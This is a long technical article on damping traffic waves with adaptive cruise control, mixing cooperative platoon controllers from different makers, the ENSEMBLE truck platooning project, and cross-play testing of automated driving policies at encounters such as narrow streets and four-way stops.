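The gain formula implies that the order of the cars does not affect a wave's final size, provided that each car responds only to the one ahead and the disturbance stays small. Bahavarnia and Taha note that order also does not affect whether a ring of cars is stable.

The order of the cars affects how large a ripple becomes inside the line. If 54 cars of type A drive in front of 46 of type B, a 37-second ripple of 1 km/h grows to about 25 km/h by the last type A car, and the type B cars then reduce it to just under 1 km/h. If the two types are spread evenly, the ripple never grows by more than about 13%. Real cars in the first arrangement might have stopped by the time the ripple got that large, or their ACC might have switched off, so the formula would no longer describe them.

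Yue, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Disturbance Suppression*, found the same advantage in a simulation of 40 vehicles on a ring, eight of them automated and connected by radio. One vehicle braked at 3 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds. The resulting dip in speed almost disappeared within a few vehicles when the eight were spread evenly, but passed through nearly the whole line when they were in one block, with a random arrangement falling in between. A single braking event is weak evidence, because its effect depends on how far behind it the next automated vehicle is. But spacing the automated vehicles evenly limits that distance wherever the braking starts, and Yue and colleagues found little benefit from grouping them when the human drivers were very unstable.

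Position also matters if every driver keeps creating new disturbances, because a good damping car can clear the waves that reach it, but the drivers behind it start making new ones. Martínez (2023), in *Mitigation of Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves with Intelligent Vehicles*, simulated drivers who misjudge the gap ahead by a random amount, so that speed fluctuations build up along the line even behind a leader at constant speed. A few better-equipped vehicles were placed at random among the 200 simulated. At a share of 1%, cars that measured the gap perfectly but otherwise drove like people made almost no difference. Cars that averaged the gaps to the two vehicles ahead reduced the speed fluctuations of the last vehicle by 25%. Cars that received the average traffic density by radio reduced them by more than 30%, because they ignored the car ahead and in effect led a new line.

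### One controlled car on a ring

Sugiyama and colleagues ran the 2008 experiment in which 22 drivers produced a jam on a 230-metre circular track, with about 10 metres of road per car.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars and added one car that could control its own speed. They let a stop-and-go wave form, then switched on the control.

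A single type B car could not have calmed that ring. If the 20 other drivers amplified waves as type A does, they would enlarge a 21-second wave about tenfold, so the controlled car would have to pass on less than about a tenth of it for the wave to shrink. Type B passes on 84%. Stern's first program avoided this problem by holding a chosen speed instead of following the car ahead. It slowed only when the gap fell below 6 metres, or below a larger distance if the car was closing in, and commanded a stop at 4.5 metres. Driving steadily at the traffic's average speed takes no longer than repeatedly stopping and starting with it.

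In experiment A an observer outside the car chose the speed. In experiment B a trained person drove to a target speed without the program. In experiment C a second program calculated the target speed from the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

| Experiment | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
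|---|---|---|---|
| A, program with a chosen speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C, program that finds its own speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The trained driver's success means that the way of driving steadies the traffic, whether a person or a program carries it out. The controlled car's speed has to be right, though. In experiment A the best speed was 7.5 metres per second. At 8 the car was going faster than the traffic could sustain, and a wave came back. When Stern and colleagues returned to 7.5, the spread of speeds fell only to 1.14, compared with 0.64 earlier. The wave reappeared after they switched the control off.

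This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the same drivers on the same track changed their behaviour when one car did. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, because the table uses the best period of each run and the other drivers had instructions to close any gap that opened, which kept them from smoothing the wave themselves.

Stern and colleagues concluded that controlling less than 5% of vehicles could be enough to manage traffic flow, but that figure is optimistic because it comes from a small ring. Only waves that fit round a ring a whole number of times can persist, so a short ring excludes very slow waves that would grow along a long line of cars. In *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021) calculated this effect using a standard model of human drivers. Traffic that was stable on a small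 ring became unstable as they added cars at the same spacing, and for a very large ring the condition for stability became the same as for an open line. They found that a controller can damp every oscillation, but this requires more automated cars among the human-driven ones.

### The motorway test near Nashville

The CIRCLES project, a consortium of universities, car makers and Tennessee's transport department, tested the idea on Interstate 24 from November 14 to 18, 2022, by sending 100 cars with modified ACC into the morning rush hour. About 300 cameras on poles covered four miles of the road, and the consortium collected 3,800 hours of driving data (Temple University, 2023). In *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) call it the largest experiment of its kind so far and report that the cars ran several different control programs.

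The most direct result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), in which a single car drove more smoothly in one of the four lanes. The cameras tracked every vehicle around it, and speeds came to vary less, both over time and between vehicles. The nearby drivers were ordinary commuters who could change lanes, so the conditions were much closer to everyday traffic than those on the ring.

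The energy results are less certain. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's work with controllers trained by trial and error in simulation, reports savings of 15% to 20%, above the project's 10% target, but only for traffic near the controlled cars. The consortium had no fuel meters in the commuters' cars, so it calculated their energy use from their recorded movements. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the savings depend heavily on the accuracy of the energy models. That paper checked the models against real vehicles on rollers, which makes the figures more credible, but they are still estimates.

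Nobody could rerun the same morning without the 100 cars, whereas Stern's team could switch the control off on the ring. These results also do not give the smallest share of controlled cars that would keep a motorway free of waves. In an announcement, Vanderbilt University says that one car could influence up to 20 around it, and attributes the idea behind the test to the earlier closed-track study. That track held 20 or 21 other cars, so the figure does not measure how far the influence reaches on a motorway.

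Lane changes are the largest gap in the theory. All the formulas here describe a single lane, where a car cannot pull out from behind another or cut in front of a slower one. A lane change can start a wave or fill the gap that a damping car needs. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022), a theoretical paper on cars that respond to traffic behind them as well as ahead, says that lane changes and overtaking still need extensive work. It suggests that drivers will be less likely to overtake a car that takes their interests into account, which is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The result from Hayat's team shows that damping can survive some lane changing, but not how many more controlled cars are needed to compensate.

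The formulas also assume small disturbances, so an engineer can use them to predict whether steady traffic will break down, but not whether an existing jam will dissolve. The ring and the motorway are better evidence for that.

### Estimates of the share

In an experiment in China, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) varied the share of automated cars in a line of traffic. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* reports the tests, which used six automated cars in lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles on a straight test track in October 2021. Excluding the leader, the automated shares were 100%, 67%, 50% and 32%. The leader held a steady 20 or 30 km/h, so the followers created all the waves. The researchers also ran the three longer lines with people driving the six automated cars.

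With 67% of the cars automated, the line's speed fluctuated clearly less. At the lower speed, its average speed fluctuated by 0.42 km/h, compared with 1.62 km/h when people drove all the cars. At 50% and 32%, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on the growth of waves from car to car. However, in the 20-vehicle line at 30 km/h, average speed fluctuated about half as much with automation on (1.12 against 2.31 km/h).

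This result does not establish a threshold between 50% and 67% for stabilising vehicles, because the six cars were slightly string unstable themselves. They used k1 = 0.3, k2 = 0.3 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, which gives a left side of 1.575 in the no-delay condition, too low for string stability even before counting delays in their engines and brakes. This agrees with the slight growth that Zheng's team saw in the fully automated line. Such cars can slow the growth of waves by replacing drivers who amplify them more, but they cannot cancel waves that others have enlarged.

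Theory gives lower shares when the controlled cars damp properly. With 24 identical human drivers, Bahavarnia and Taha found that the average-gain condition required 15.4% of cars to be controlled, which rounds up to five cars, or 17.2% of the total. On the finite ring in their model, four were enough, or 14.3%. When they varied the drivers' settings by up to 15%, the ring needed five controlled cars and the average-gain condition required six.

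Those drivers were only mildly unstable. Putting their settings into the gain formula gives a peak gain of about 1.024, much lower than for the commercial ACC cars in the road and track tests. Suppose a damping car removes 15% of a given wave. If the other cars each enlarge that wave by 2.4%, the line needs 13% damping cars to keep the wave from growing. If they each enlarge it by 23%, the average growth in Gunter's line of seven sedans, it needs 56%. An assessor cannot apply the share from one mixture to another without measuring both kinds of car.

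The smallest workable number also leaves little room for error. In another of Bahavarnia and Taha's examples, one controlled car stabilised a ring with 12 varied human drivers, although the stricter condition required three. With one instead of three, the vehicles strayed 28% further from their steady positions, and a 92% smaller change in the drivers' behaviour could make the ring unstable again. People drive differently when they are tired, in a hurry or in the rain, so a planner has good reason to choose three.

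Yue and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles and tested whether a sudden disturbance died out within a short distance, a stricter standard than whether a wave eventually shrinks. Meeting it took an automated share of about 60%, and congestion nearly disappeared at 80%. These shares are higher partly because the standard is stricter.

### The cost of damping

A car needs room ahead of it to absorb a wave. Suppose the speed of the car in front swings by 5 metres per second either side of its average every 40 seconds. If the follower holds that average speed, the gap between them will grow and shrink by about 32 metres either side of its own average. Other drivers may move into that gap on a motorway, which can't happen on a ring.

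Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car in the worked example is 5 metres long, keeps a standstill gap of 5 metres and travels at 25 metres per second, a steady lane of type A cars carries about 1,895 vehicles an hour. A lane with 46% type B cars carries about 1,690, which is 11% fewer. This comparison overstates type A's advantage, because a lane of type A cars would not stay steady and could lose flow after a large dip, as the short-gap line in Hungary did.

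The experiments found both gains and losses of this size. Zheng's line of ten was about 30% longer with automation on, so the same stretch of road held fewer cars. Flow rose by 14% in Stern's experiment A and fell by 2.5% in experiment C. Whether damping raises flow overall depends on how much capacity the waves were wasting and how much space the controller needs to remove them.

A designer can save road space by making the damping car react harder, or by using more such cars. If type B keeps the same 1.5-second gap as type A, with its other settings unchanged, it must make up 79% of the line instead of 46%. Raising k2 from 0.6 to 1 lowers that share to 52%, but passengers then feel sharper braking and acceleration in response to small speed changes. Zheng and colleagues likewise found in simulation that a larger k2 made their 20-vehicle line steadier and slightly shorter, but they had not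 yet tried it on the track.

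## Combining cooperative controllers from different makers in one platoon

Radio is another way to save road space, since it lets CACC cars follow more closely than ACC cars. But unlike an ACC car, a CACC car depends on other makers' cars. Engineers design its program around particular data from particular vehicles and around assumptions about how those vehicles move.

Most studies of platoons use the same controller in every car. *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence* (Ghiro, Franceschini and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates platoons that mix three well-known controllers, which differ in the spacing they aim for and in which vehicles' data they use.

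### Three controllers and their formulas

In the formulas below, "command" means the acceleration a program requests from the engine and brakes. The simulated cars respond to it with a lag of about half a second.

The *Ploeg* controller keeps a constant time gap T, set to 0.5 seconds, and uses data only from the vehicle ahead:

rate of change of command = (1/T) × [command ahead − own command + 0.2 × (gap − T × speed) + 0.7 × (speed ahead − speed − T × own acceleration)]

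A Ploeg car behaves like an ACC car with faster reactions and a shorter gap, about 16 metres at 100 km/h compared with about 35 for the study's ACC cars.

The *PATH* controller keeps a constant distance at any speed, about 5 metres in these simulations. It uses data from the vehicle ahead and from the platoon's leader. With the study's settings, its formula is

command = 0.5 × command ahead + 0.5 × leader's command + 0.3 × (speed ahead − speed) + 0.1 × (leader's speed − speed) + 0.04 × (gap − 5 metres)

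Because the leader's command reaches every car directly, a line of PATH cars speeds up and slows down almost like a rigid rod. (A summary table in the paper swaps the spacing rules of Ploeg and PATH, but the formulas show that this is a slip.)

The *GSBL* controller also aims for a constant distance of about 5 metres, but it works as if springs and dampers connected the cars. It uses data from the vehicle behind as well as the one ahead, plus a reference speed that normally comes from the leader. For a car in the middle of the platoon, the formula simplifies to

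command = 0.7 × (gap ahead − gap behind) + 0.71 × (speed ahead + speed behind − 2 × speed) + 0.71 × (reference speed − speed)

When all speeds are equal, only the first term remains, so the car settles where the gap ahead equals the gap behind. The last car has no car behind it, so it targets a gap of 5 metres ahead. In a platoon of GSBL cars, the 5-metre spacing therefore spreads forward from the tail.

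### Why the assumptions clash

In one example, a PATH car, a Ploeg car and two more PATH cars follow an independent leader. Under the original PATH rule, the cars behind the Ploeg car take half of the leader's command. This works if every car in between moves in step with the leader, but the Ploeg car does not. When the leader speeds up from 100 to 110 km/h, the Ploeg car's target gap grows by 1.4 metres, so it drops back while the PATH car behind it is already accelerating. When the leader slows, the Ploeg car closes up on the vehicle ahead while the PATH car behind it is already braking.

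Ghiro and colleagues address this problem by redefining each car's leader as the nearest vehicle ahead that runs a different controller. In the example, the last two PATH cars now take the Ploeg car as their leader and move rigidly behind it. This works because PATH makes no assumption about how a leader drives. When the researchers made the first vehicle's speed rise and fall every ten seconds, the gaps behind the Ploeg car varied less with the new rule than with the old one.

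The repair needs some agreement between makers, because a car can apply the rule only if it knows which controllers the vehicles ahead are running. The standard awareness messages that connected cars broadcast do not include this. Ghiro and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, meaning it seems reasonable but they have not proved that it is the best choice or that it always works.

GSBL causes a different problem, which the leader rule does not solve. Suppose two GSBL cars follow the first vehicle and a Ploeg car comes last. The Ploeg car keeps its usual gap of 16 metres. The GSBL car in front of it now has a larger gap behind than ahead, so it slows until both are 16 metres. The GSBL car ahead of that one then does the same. The single Ploeg car has increased the three gaps from a total of 15 metres to 48, the same total that three Ploeg cars would leave.

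The GSBL design also has an emergency mode, because the normal formula reacts too slowly to hard braking. The original version assumes every car runs GSBL. In a mixed platoon, it would make the first GSBL car drop back to an ACC gap, breaking up the platoon. Ghiro and colleagues replaced it with a simpler trigger. A GSBL car enters emergency mode when its leader commands braking of at least 2 metres per second squared, or when the gap is 4 metres or less and shrinking. It then aims for the speed the leader will have one second later.

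All the study's results depend on these two repairs, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if makers put their controllers on the road unchanged.

### What happened in the simulations

Ghiro and colleagues tested every combination of the three controllers in platoons of four and eight vehicles. The first vehicle always drove independently, which leaves 27 combinations for four vehicles and 2,187 for eight. For 16 vehicles there are more than 14 million, so they tested 1,000 chosen at random. In one test, the first vehicle's speed swung between 90 and 110 km/h every ten seconds. In the other, it made an emergency stop from 100 km/h, braking at 8 metres per second squared.

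To measure safety, they compared the smallest gap each car reached with the smallest gap at the same position in a platoon where every car ran that car's controller. The table gives the worst loss of spacing during emergency braking.

| Vehicles in platoon | All three controllers | Ploeg and PATH only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 m | 0.35 m |
| 8 | 2.80 m | 0.75 m |
| 16 | 3.65 m | no mixed result given |

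In all three of the worst cases, the car that lost the spacing was running GSBL. Ghiro and colleagues describe the four-vehicle loss as about one metre, but it was 1.78 metres in their results. Their conclusion that the gaps never came close to a collision risk is also too generous, at least for the 16-vehicle case. A GSBL car aims for 5 metres, so a loss of 3.65 metres leaves at most about 1.4 metres to the car ahead during an emergency stop. The cars had perfect radio communication and identical brakes, and a wet road or a worn brake could close the remaining gap.

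Ploeg and PATH mix much better. Four years earlier, *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities* (Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno) had tested those two alone, with an early form of the leader rule. In 200 random mixes of 16 cars, the worst loss of spacing was 0.41 metres. The leader only varied its speed between 95 and 105 km/h, so nobody has shown how a long mix of Ploeg and PATH behaves in an emergency stop.

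Segata and Lo Cigno helped to design GSBL and also co-wrote the 2025 study in which it did worst, so favouritism towards their own controller would not explain the result.

Mixed platoons save road space. Ghiro and colleagues divided the total length of the gaps in a line of ACC cars by the total in the platoon. The ratio was about 7 for platoons of only PATH or only GSBL cars and 2.2 for Ploeg, with most mixtures in between. These ratios leave out the length of the cars. If each car is 5 metres long, a PATH car takes up 10 metres of road, including the gap, and an ACC car about 40, so a PATH platoon needs about a quarter of the road that ACC cars do.

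The order of the cars also matters, unlike in lines where each car responds only to the one ahead. A Ploeg car followed by two GSBL cars needs gaps of about 16, 5 and 5 metres, or 26 metres in total. With the Ploeg car at the back, the same three cars need a total of 48 metres. The second order was also less comfortable. During the emergency stop, the first GSBL car's peak acceleration or braking was 1.42 metres per second squared higher than that of an ACC car in the same position. A platoon-matching service with data on each car's controller could avoid some of the extra distance and discomfort by choosing the order.

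### Mixed platoons in busy traffic

Ghiro and colleagues then simulated platoons among ordinary ACC cars on a three-lane ring 10 km long. They varied the traffic density from 10 to 180 cars per kilometre, the platoon length from 4 to 16 cars, and the share of cars in platoons from 25% to 75%. They ran each of the 380 set-ups ten times.

Platoons increased the number of cars per hour at every density, and longer and more numerous platoons increased it more. Mixed platoons carried more traffic than platoons of only Ploeg cars, because the PATH and GSBL cars in them kept shorter gaps. Speeds varied slightly more with mixed platoons than with uniform ones, mostly because faster cars had to slow down before overtaking slower ones.

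At high densities some simulations ended in a crash. Every crash happened in a scenario with GSBL cars, either in platoons of their own or in a mixture, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation. The immediate causes varied and included reckless lane changes by cars outside the platoons. The traffic counts at those densities include only the runs without a crash.

The surrounding traffic was also easier to deal with than real traffic. The simulated ACC's settings give a value of 2.12 in the no-delay condition for string stability, just above the required 2, while all seven commercial cars that Gunter and colleagues measured were below 0.9. Ghiro and colleagues simulated a road with only human drivers, where stop-and-go waves formed, but they never mixed human drivers with platoons. *Dynamic stability analysis of mixed-composition platoons with spatially weighted cooperative control* (Dai,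 Ge and colleagues, 2026) does include human drivers. It found that connected cars at the front or centre of the platoon damped disturbances, while platoons with those cars at the rear soon became unstable.

### Seven truck makers in one platoon

Truck makers have tried mixed-brand platoons on real roads. The ENSEMBLE project ran from 2018 to 2022 with 19 partners and €20 million of European Union funding, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022). On September 23, 2021, trucks from DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Renault, Scania and Volvo drove as one platoon near Barcelona, as the project partner ERTICO reported.

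Each maker in the project kept its own distance controller, sensors, brakes and driver display. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary "white-label truck" that has only the features all brands share. Those features cover the radio messages, the procedures for joining and leaving a platoon, and the information that trucks exchange about the platoon.

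Each truck broadcasts its position, length, speed and actual acceleration, along with the acceleration it has just commanded, which is the earliest sign that its speed will change. Before acting on these messages, a truck has to check that they come from the vehicle directly in front and not from one in the next lane. It calculates the distance to the sender from the two trucks' satellite positions and the sender's length, then compares this with the distance its radar measures. If the two distances agree to within about 5 metres, the truck can join.

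The specification also lets the trucks in a platoon stay together on hills without revealing anything about their makers' controllers. Each truck passes forward its own maximum acceleration or the limit it received from the truck behind, whichever is lower. The lead truck therefore receives the highest acceleration that all the trucks behind it can match.

The makers kept their distance controllers private but set limits on what the controllers could do. A controller had to keep a time gap of about 1.4 to 1.6 seconds without enlarging disturbances, and the gap could never fall below 0.8 seconds. It could not brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared until it had warned the driver of a possible collision.

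These limits avoid most of the problems seen in Ghiro's simulations. Every truck kept a time gap and needed messages only from its immediate neighbours, so no truck's controller relied on assumptions about a distant leader. The demonstration is good evidence that competing makers can share messages and joining procedures, but it does not show that vehicles with controllers as different as Ploeg and GSBL can drive a few metres apart.

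### What the truck makers gave up

The project had planned to use time gaps of 0.8 seconds, with the driver ready to take over if something failed. A safety analysis found that drivers would get used to the automation and might need more than two seconds to react. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 44 metres in two seconds, while a 0.8-second gap is 18 metres. Mascalchi and colleagues report that the partners therefore split the plan into two functions. They built a "support function" with ACC-like gaps and a responsible driver in every truck. They specified but did not build an "autonomous function", in which up to two driverless trucks follow a human-driven one at gaps as short as 0.3 seconds.

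Most of the economic benefit was lost without the short gaps. The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, says the support function saved no fuel because trucks already drive about 1.5 seconds apart. It found a direct business case for fleet owners only in the autonomous function, mainly through lower driver costs. *Truck platooning projects, programs and cooperation groups* (Schmeitz, 2022) describes a German trial in which two trucks from the same maker, MAN, drove 15 to 21 metres apart and used 3% to 4% less fuel.

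The project originally planned to drive vehicles from six brands in real traffic across national borders, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. A seventh brand joined, but because of the pandemic, all seven came together for the first time at the final event in Spain.

At that event, the engineers found that the makers had interpreted one rule of the protocol in two ways. When a truck joins, the platoon switches to a new encryption key, and the other trucks have to update the number of trucks in the platoon and their own positions in it. Some trucks updated these numbers as soon as they received the new key, while others waited until the whole platoon had started using it. The engineers found a temporary fix for the demonstration and left the permanent one to the standards process.

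According to *EU ENSEMBLE Project*, a paper on the project's reference design, the makers had a shared working version of the common software to test their own versions against, and Daimler Truck built that shared version directly into its system. Groups of two to four brands had also met for earlier tests. Mismatches remained despite these steps, so an assessor should not assume that a written protocol, a reference version and tests in small groups are enough to find every mismatch.

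### When the messages stop

In the simulations by Ghiro and colleagues, cars received messages at least ten times a second and none were lost. Real radio is less reliable. ENSEMBLE trucks sent control messages every 50 milliseconds and raised an alarm only after 150 milliseconds without one, so two messages in a row could be lost without triggering it. A request to split the platoon could be lost in the same way if a truck sent it only once. In one stress test with eight trucks, checking the messages' digital signatures took so much computing that it disrupted communication.

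A CACC car that stops receiving messages can fall back to plain ACC, but it then needs a longer gap. ENSEMBLE trucks already drove at ACC distances, so they could simply split the platoon. A PATH car travelling at 100 km/h, 5 metres behind another, would have to widen its gap by about 30 metres to match the ACC cars in Ghiro's simulations. ENSEMBLE's rules let a truck that is widening its gap drive at most 10 km/h slower than the lead vehicle. At that rate, the PATH car would need at least 11 seconds, and for most of that time it would be too close for ACC. *MPC-based controller switching strategy for string stability and safety of vehicle platoons*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, proposes starting a gradual switch to ACC once message delays pass a calculated limit, which would avoid a sudden change of controller.

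Falling back to ACC also affects the traffic behind. In *Frequency-domain stability analysis of mixed traffic flow considering communication degradation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate what share of cars must be connected so that disturbances don't grow at any speed. They assume that the cars are in random order and that a connected car can use CACC only if the vehicle ahead is also connected. If the share of connected cars is p, then p² of all vehicles use CACC, p × (1 − p) fall back to ACC, and the rest have human drivers. They then apply the average-gain condition to this mixture.

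If every connected car could keep using CACC, even behind a human driver, 87.3% of vehicles would have to be connected. With the fallback, the required share rises to 96.0%. If messages between two connected cars also fail 5% of the time, it rises to 99.7%. At a failure rate of 5.75%, even connecting every car is not enough.

The controllers' settings explain why that limit is so low. Han's CACC keeps a time gap of only 0.6 seconds and scores 2.89 in the no-delay condition, so it is stable but damps slow waves weakly. The fallback ACC, with k1 = 0.23, k2 = 0.07 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, scores 0.73 and enlarges them strongly. In the slow-wave approximation, it takes between 17 and 18 of these CACC cars to cancel the effect of one ACC car, so slow waves grow once more than about one car in 18 has fallen back.

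The exact percentages apply only to this model, which has a single lane, small disturbances and one CACC program for all connected cars. They also apply only to the speeds at which traffic is hardest to keep stable. In the basic version of the model, traffic above about 21 metres per second (76 km/h) was stable at any share of connected cars. Han and colleagues checked their model of human drivers against 266 recorded braking events on an American motorway, but those recordings include no connected cars, so they cannot be used to test the thresholds.

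The calculation suggests that makers should give the fallback program as much attention as the radio. Raising the fallback's k2 from 0.07 to 0.5 would bring its score just above 2. In the model, a road where every car is connected would then stay stable however often messages failed. Real cars also have delays, so they would need a larger k2 or a longer time gap.

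## Testing who goes first when two driving policies meet

Cars in a platoon keep a fixed order, but other cars have to work out who goes first when they meet in a street with room for only one, at a four-way stop, or at the end of a merging lane. Traffic law settles many of these encounters, but not all. At an American four-way stop, drivers who arrive together give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive together, every driver has a car on the right, so this rule doesn't determine who goes first.

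Human drivers settle who goes first with a wave, a nod or a small movement of the car. A driving policy needs a rule or a learned behavior instead, which works only if it is compatible with the behavior of the policy in the other car.

### The game of chicken

In the *game of chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A meeting in a narrow street is a slower version of the same game. The table gives hypothetical losses in seconds, first for car A and then for car B.

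| | B advances | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 20, 20 | 0, 4 |
| A yields | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

A loses less time by yielding if B is going to advance (4 seconds instead of 20), and by advancing if B is going to yield (0 instead of 6). The same is true for B. The game has two stable outcomes, A first or B first, each with a total delay of 4 seconds. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so the cars need a convention.

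Two sensible conventions can clash. Suppose that on a narrow stretch of road, one maker's cars give priority to the vehicle driving uphill, and another maker's cars give priority to the vehicle that arrived first. Two cars from the same maker always agree on who goes. But if the first maker's car is driving uphill and arrives second, each car has priority under its own rule, so both advance. If the first maker's car is driving downhill and arrives first, both cars wait. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which each agent waits for another and none moves.

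If slope and order of arrival are unrelated, half of the meetings between the two makers' cars go smoothly, a quarter end with both cars advancing, and a quarter end in deadlock. Neither maker would discover these failures by testing only its own cars.

### How long an encounter takes

Cars without a shared convention may still get past each other by trying several times. Suppose both cars decide independently in each round whether to advance, and the encounter ends when exactly one does. If each advances with probability q, a given round ends the encounter with probability 2q(1 − q), and the average number of rounds is 1/[2q(1 − q)]. If the cars advance with different probabilities a and b, the probability that a round ends the encounter is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

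| Chance of advancing | Average rounds | Rounds in which both advance | Rounds in which both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 4.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A round in which both cars advance is a conflict, which ends with both braking hard or, at worst, colliding. If both cars always yield or both always advance, they never get past each other.

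The quickest pair in the table is one bold car and one cautious car. The bold car goes first about 99% of the time (0.81 / 0.82), so it saves time by making the cautious car wait. This works only while the other car is cautious. Two bold cars need as many rounds as two cautious ones and have 4.5 conflicts during those rounds.

The losses in the earlier table show why makers might end up with very cautious cars. Without a convention, the game-theoretic solution is for each car to advance with a probability q that makes the other car's expected loss the same whether it advances or yields. If each round is treated as a separate game, 20q = 4q + 6(1 − q), so q is about 0.27 and the cars need 2.5 rounds on average to settle who goes first. If a conflict costs 100 seconds instead of 20, q falls to about 0.06 and the average rises to 9 rounds. The more a maker's program penalises contact, the longer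 its cars will take to get past each other.

Delays and conflicts increase with the number of cars. When four cars meet at a four-way stop and each advances with probability 0.5, exactly one advances in only a quarter of the rounds. On average, it takes 4 rounds and 2.75 conflicts before the first car gets through, compared with 2 rounds and 0.5 conflicts when two cars meet. A policy that a developer has tuned on pairs of cars can therefore do badly at a full junction.

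Real driving policies are less random than this. Two copies of the same program in mirror-image positions may make the same choice every time, and then repeating the round doesn't help. They need some difference, such as one car arriving slightly earlier, that both programs treat the same way.

### Pairing policies in a cross-play test

*Self-play* trains or tests a policy against copies of itself. *Cross-play* tests it with policies built separately. An engineer collects several policies, pairs each one with itself and with all the others, and runs every pair through the same simulated scenes. The results for five policies form a five-by-five grid, with each policy's pairing with itself on the diagonal. If the policies do clearly worse with each other than with copies of themselves, they have learned incompatible conventions.

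With the uphill rule and the first-come rule, matched pairs would succeed every time and unmatched pairs half the time. But unmatched pairs do not always score worse. A bold car and a cautious one get through faster than two cautious cars, so the unmatched pair would score better on a test that measures only time, although it has about twice as many conflicts and the same car nearly always waits. The engineer has to record conflicts, deadlocks and which car went first, as well as the time.

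The choice of scenes matters too. Cars whose paths never cross cannot conflict over who goes first, so if most scenes are like that, the average result will hide a problem in the rest.

### Policies from separate training runs

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) ran an early cross-play test of this kind in *Nocturne*, a simulator that recreates short traffic scenes, without traffic lights, recorded by Waymo's cars. Each simulated car has eight seconds to reach a set place. They trained the same program five times from different random starting points. In each of 100 scenes, they then gave half the cars a policy from one training run and the other half a policy from another. These mixed groups did about as well as groups that shared one policy.

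The cars drove poorly, however. Only 71.7% reached their goals, and 20.3% hit another car or the edge of the road. They did worst where one car had to wait for another or merge. Vinitsky and colleagues warned that conventions might clash once the policies improved. This seems the right way to read their result, since cars that have not learned to settle who goes first have no conventions that could clash.

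Simulated drivers improved quickly after that. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that, excluding some problem cases, 99.4% of cars reached their goals and 0.5% collided.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger cross-play test in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method takes a policy that imitates human drivers in one city and adapts it to another by self-play on the new city's map. They tested moves from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, pairing five training runs with one another at 29 saved stages of training. Success rates ranged from 72% to 89% across the stages, and matched and unmatched pairs differed by at most half a percentage point at any stage.

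Wang and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on conventions peculiar to one training run. That conclusion is fair, but we can infer little from it about competing makers. All five runs used the same reward and map, and the method penalises a policy for moving away from the human driving it started with. The policies probably agreed because they had learned their habits from the same people. The half-point limit is also an average over all cars. In *Nocturne*, only about a quarter of the cars had to cross another car's path. If the share was similar here, half a point overall could be two points among the cars that had to cross another's path.

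In the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran the Boston policy, without adapting it, in scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left instead of right. Its success rate was 42%, compared with 56% in Boston. In one scene, two cars running this policy collided head-on after 3.3 seconds, even though they shared a convention, because each drifted right into the oncoming lane.

The side of the road explains little of the drop, though. When the Singapore map was mirrored so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only to 44%. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to differences such as lane width, junction layout and traffic density. An assessor who checks only the conventions that are easy to name could miss most of what goes wrong. Putting a Boston-trained car and a Singapore-trained car on the same street would be a harder cross-play test than pairing five runs of one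 method.

In drone racing, however, conventions learned in training failed to carry over to races against new opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learned to race together, each with its own policy. When they raced against others from the same training run, they avoided collisions without exchanging messages. But when every drone in the race ran a copy of the same policy, only about 60% finished. A likely reason is that each policy had learned a role that fitted its training partners, such as which way to swing at the first gate, and the copies all took the same role.

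So pairing a policy with a copy of itself is not always the safer choice, because how well copies drive together depends on whether they trained with copies. The same paper found that policies trained against varied opponents kept finishing races in groups of different sizes and make-up, which suggests that developers could prepare a policy for unfamiliar opponents without knowing in advance which ones it will meet.

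### What a policy learns from driving among its own copies

Researchers at Apple ran the largest self-play experiment in driving, reported in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). A single neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The network learned from 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human driving data. It earned points for reaching a destination and lost them for faults such as collisions, leaving the lane and running red lights.

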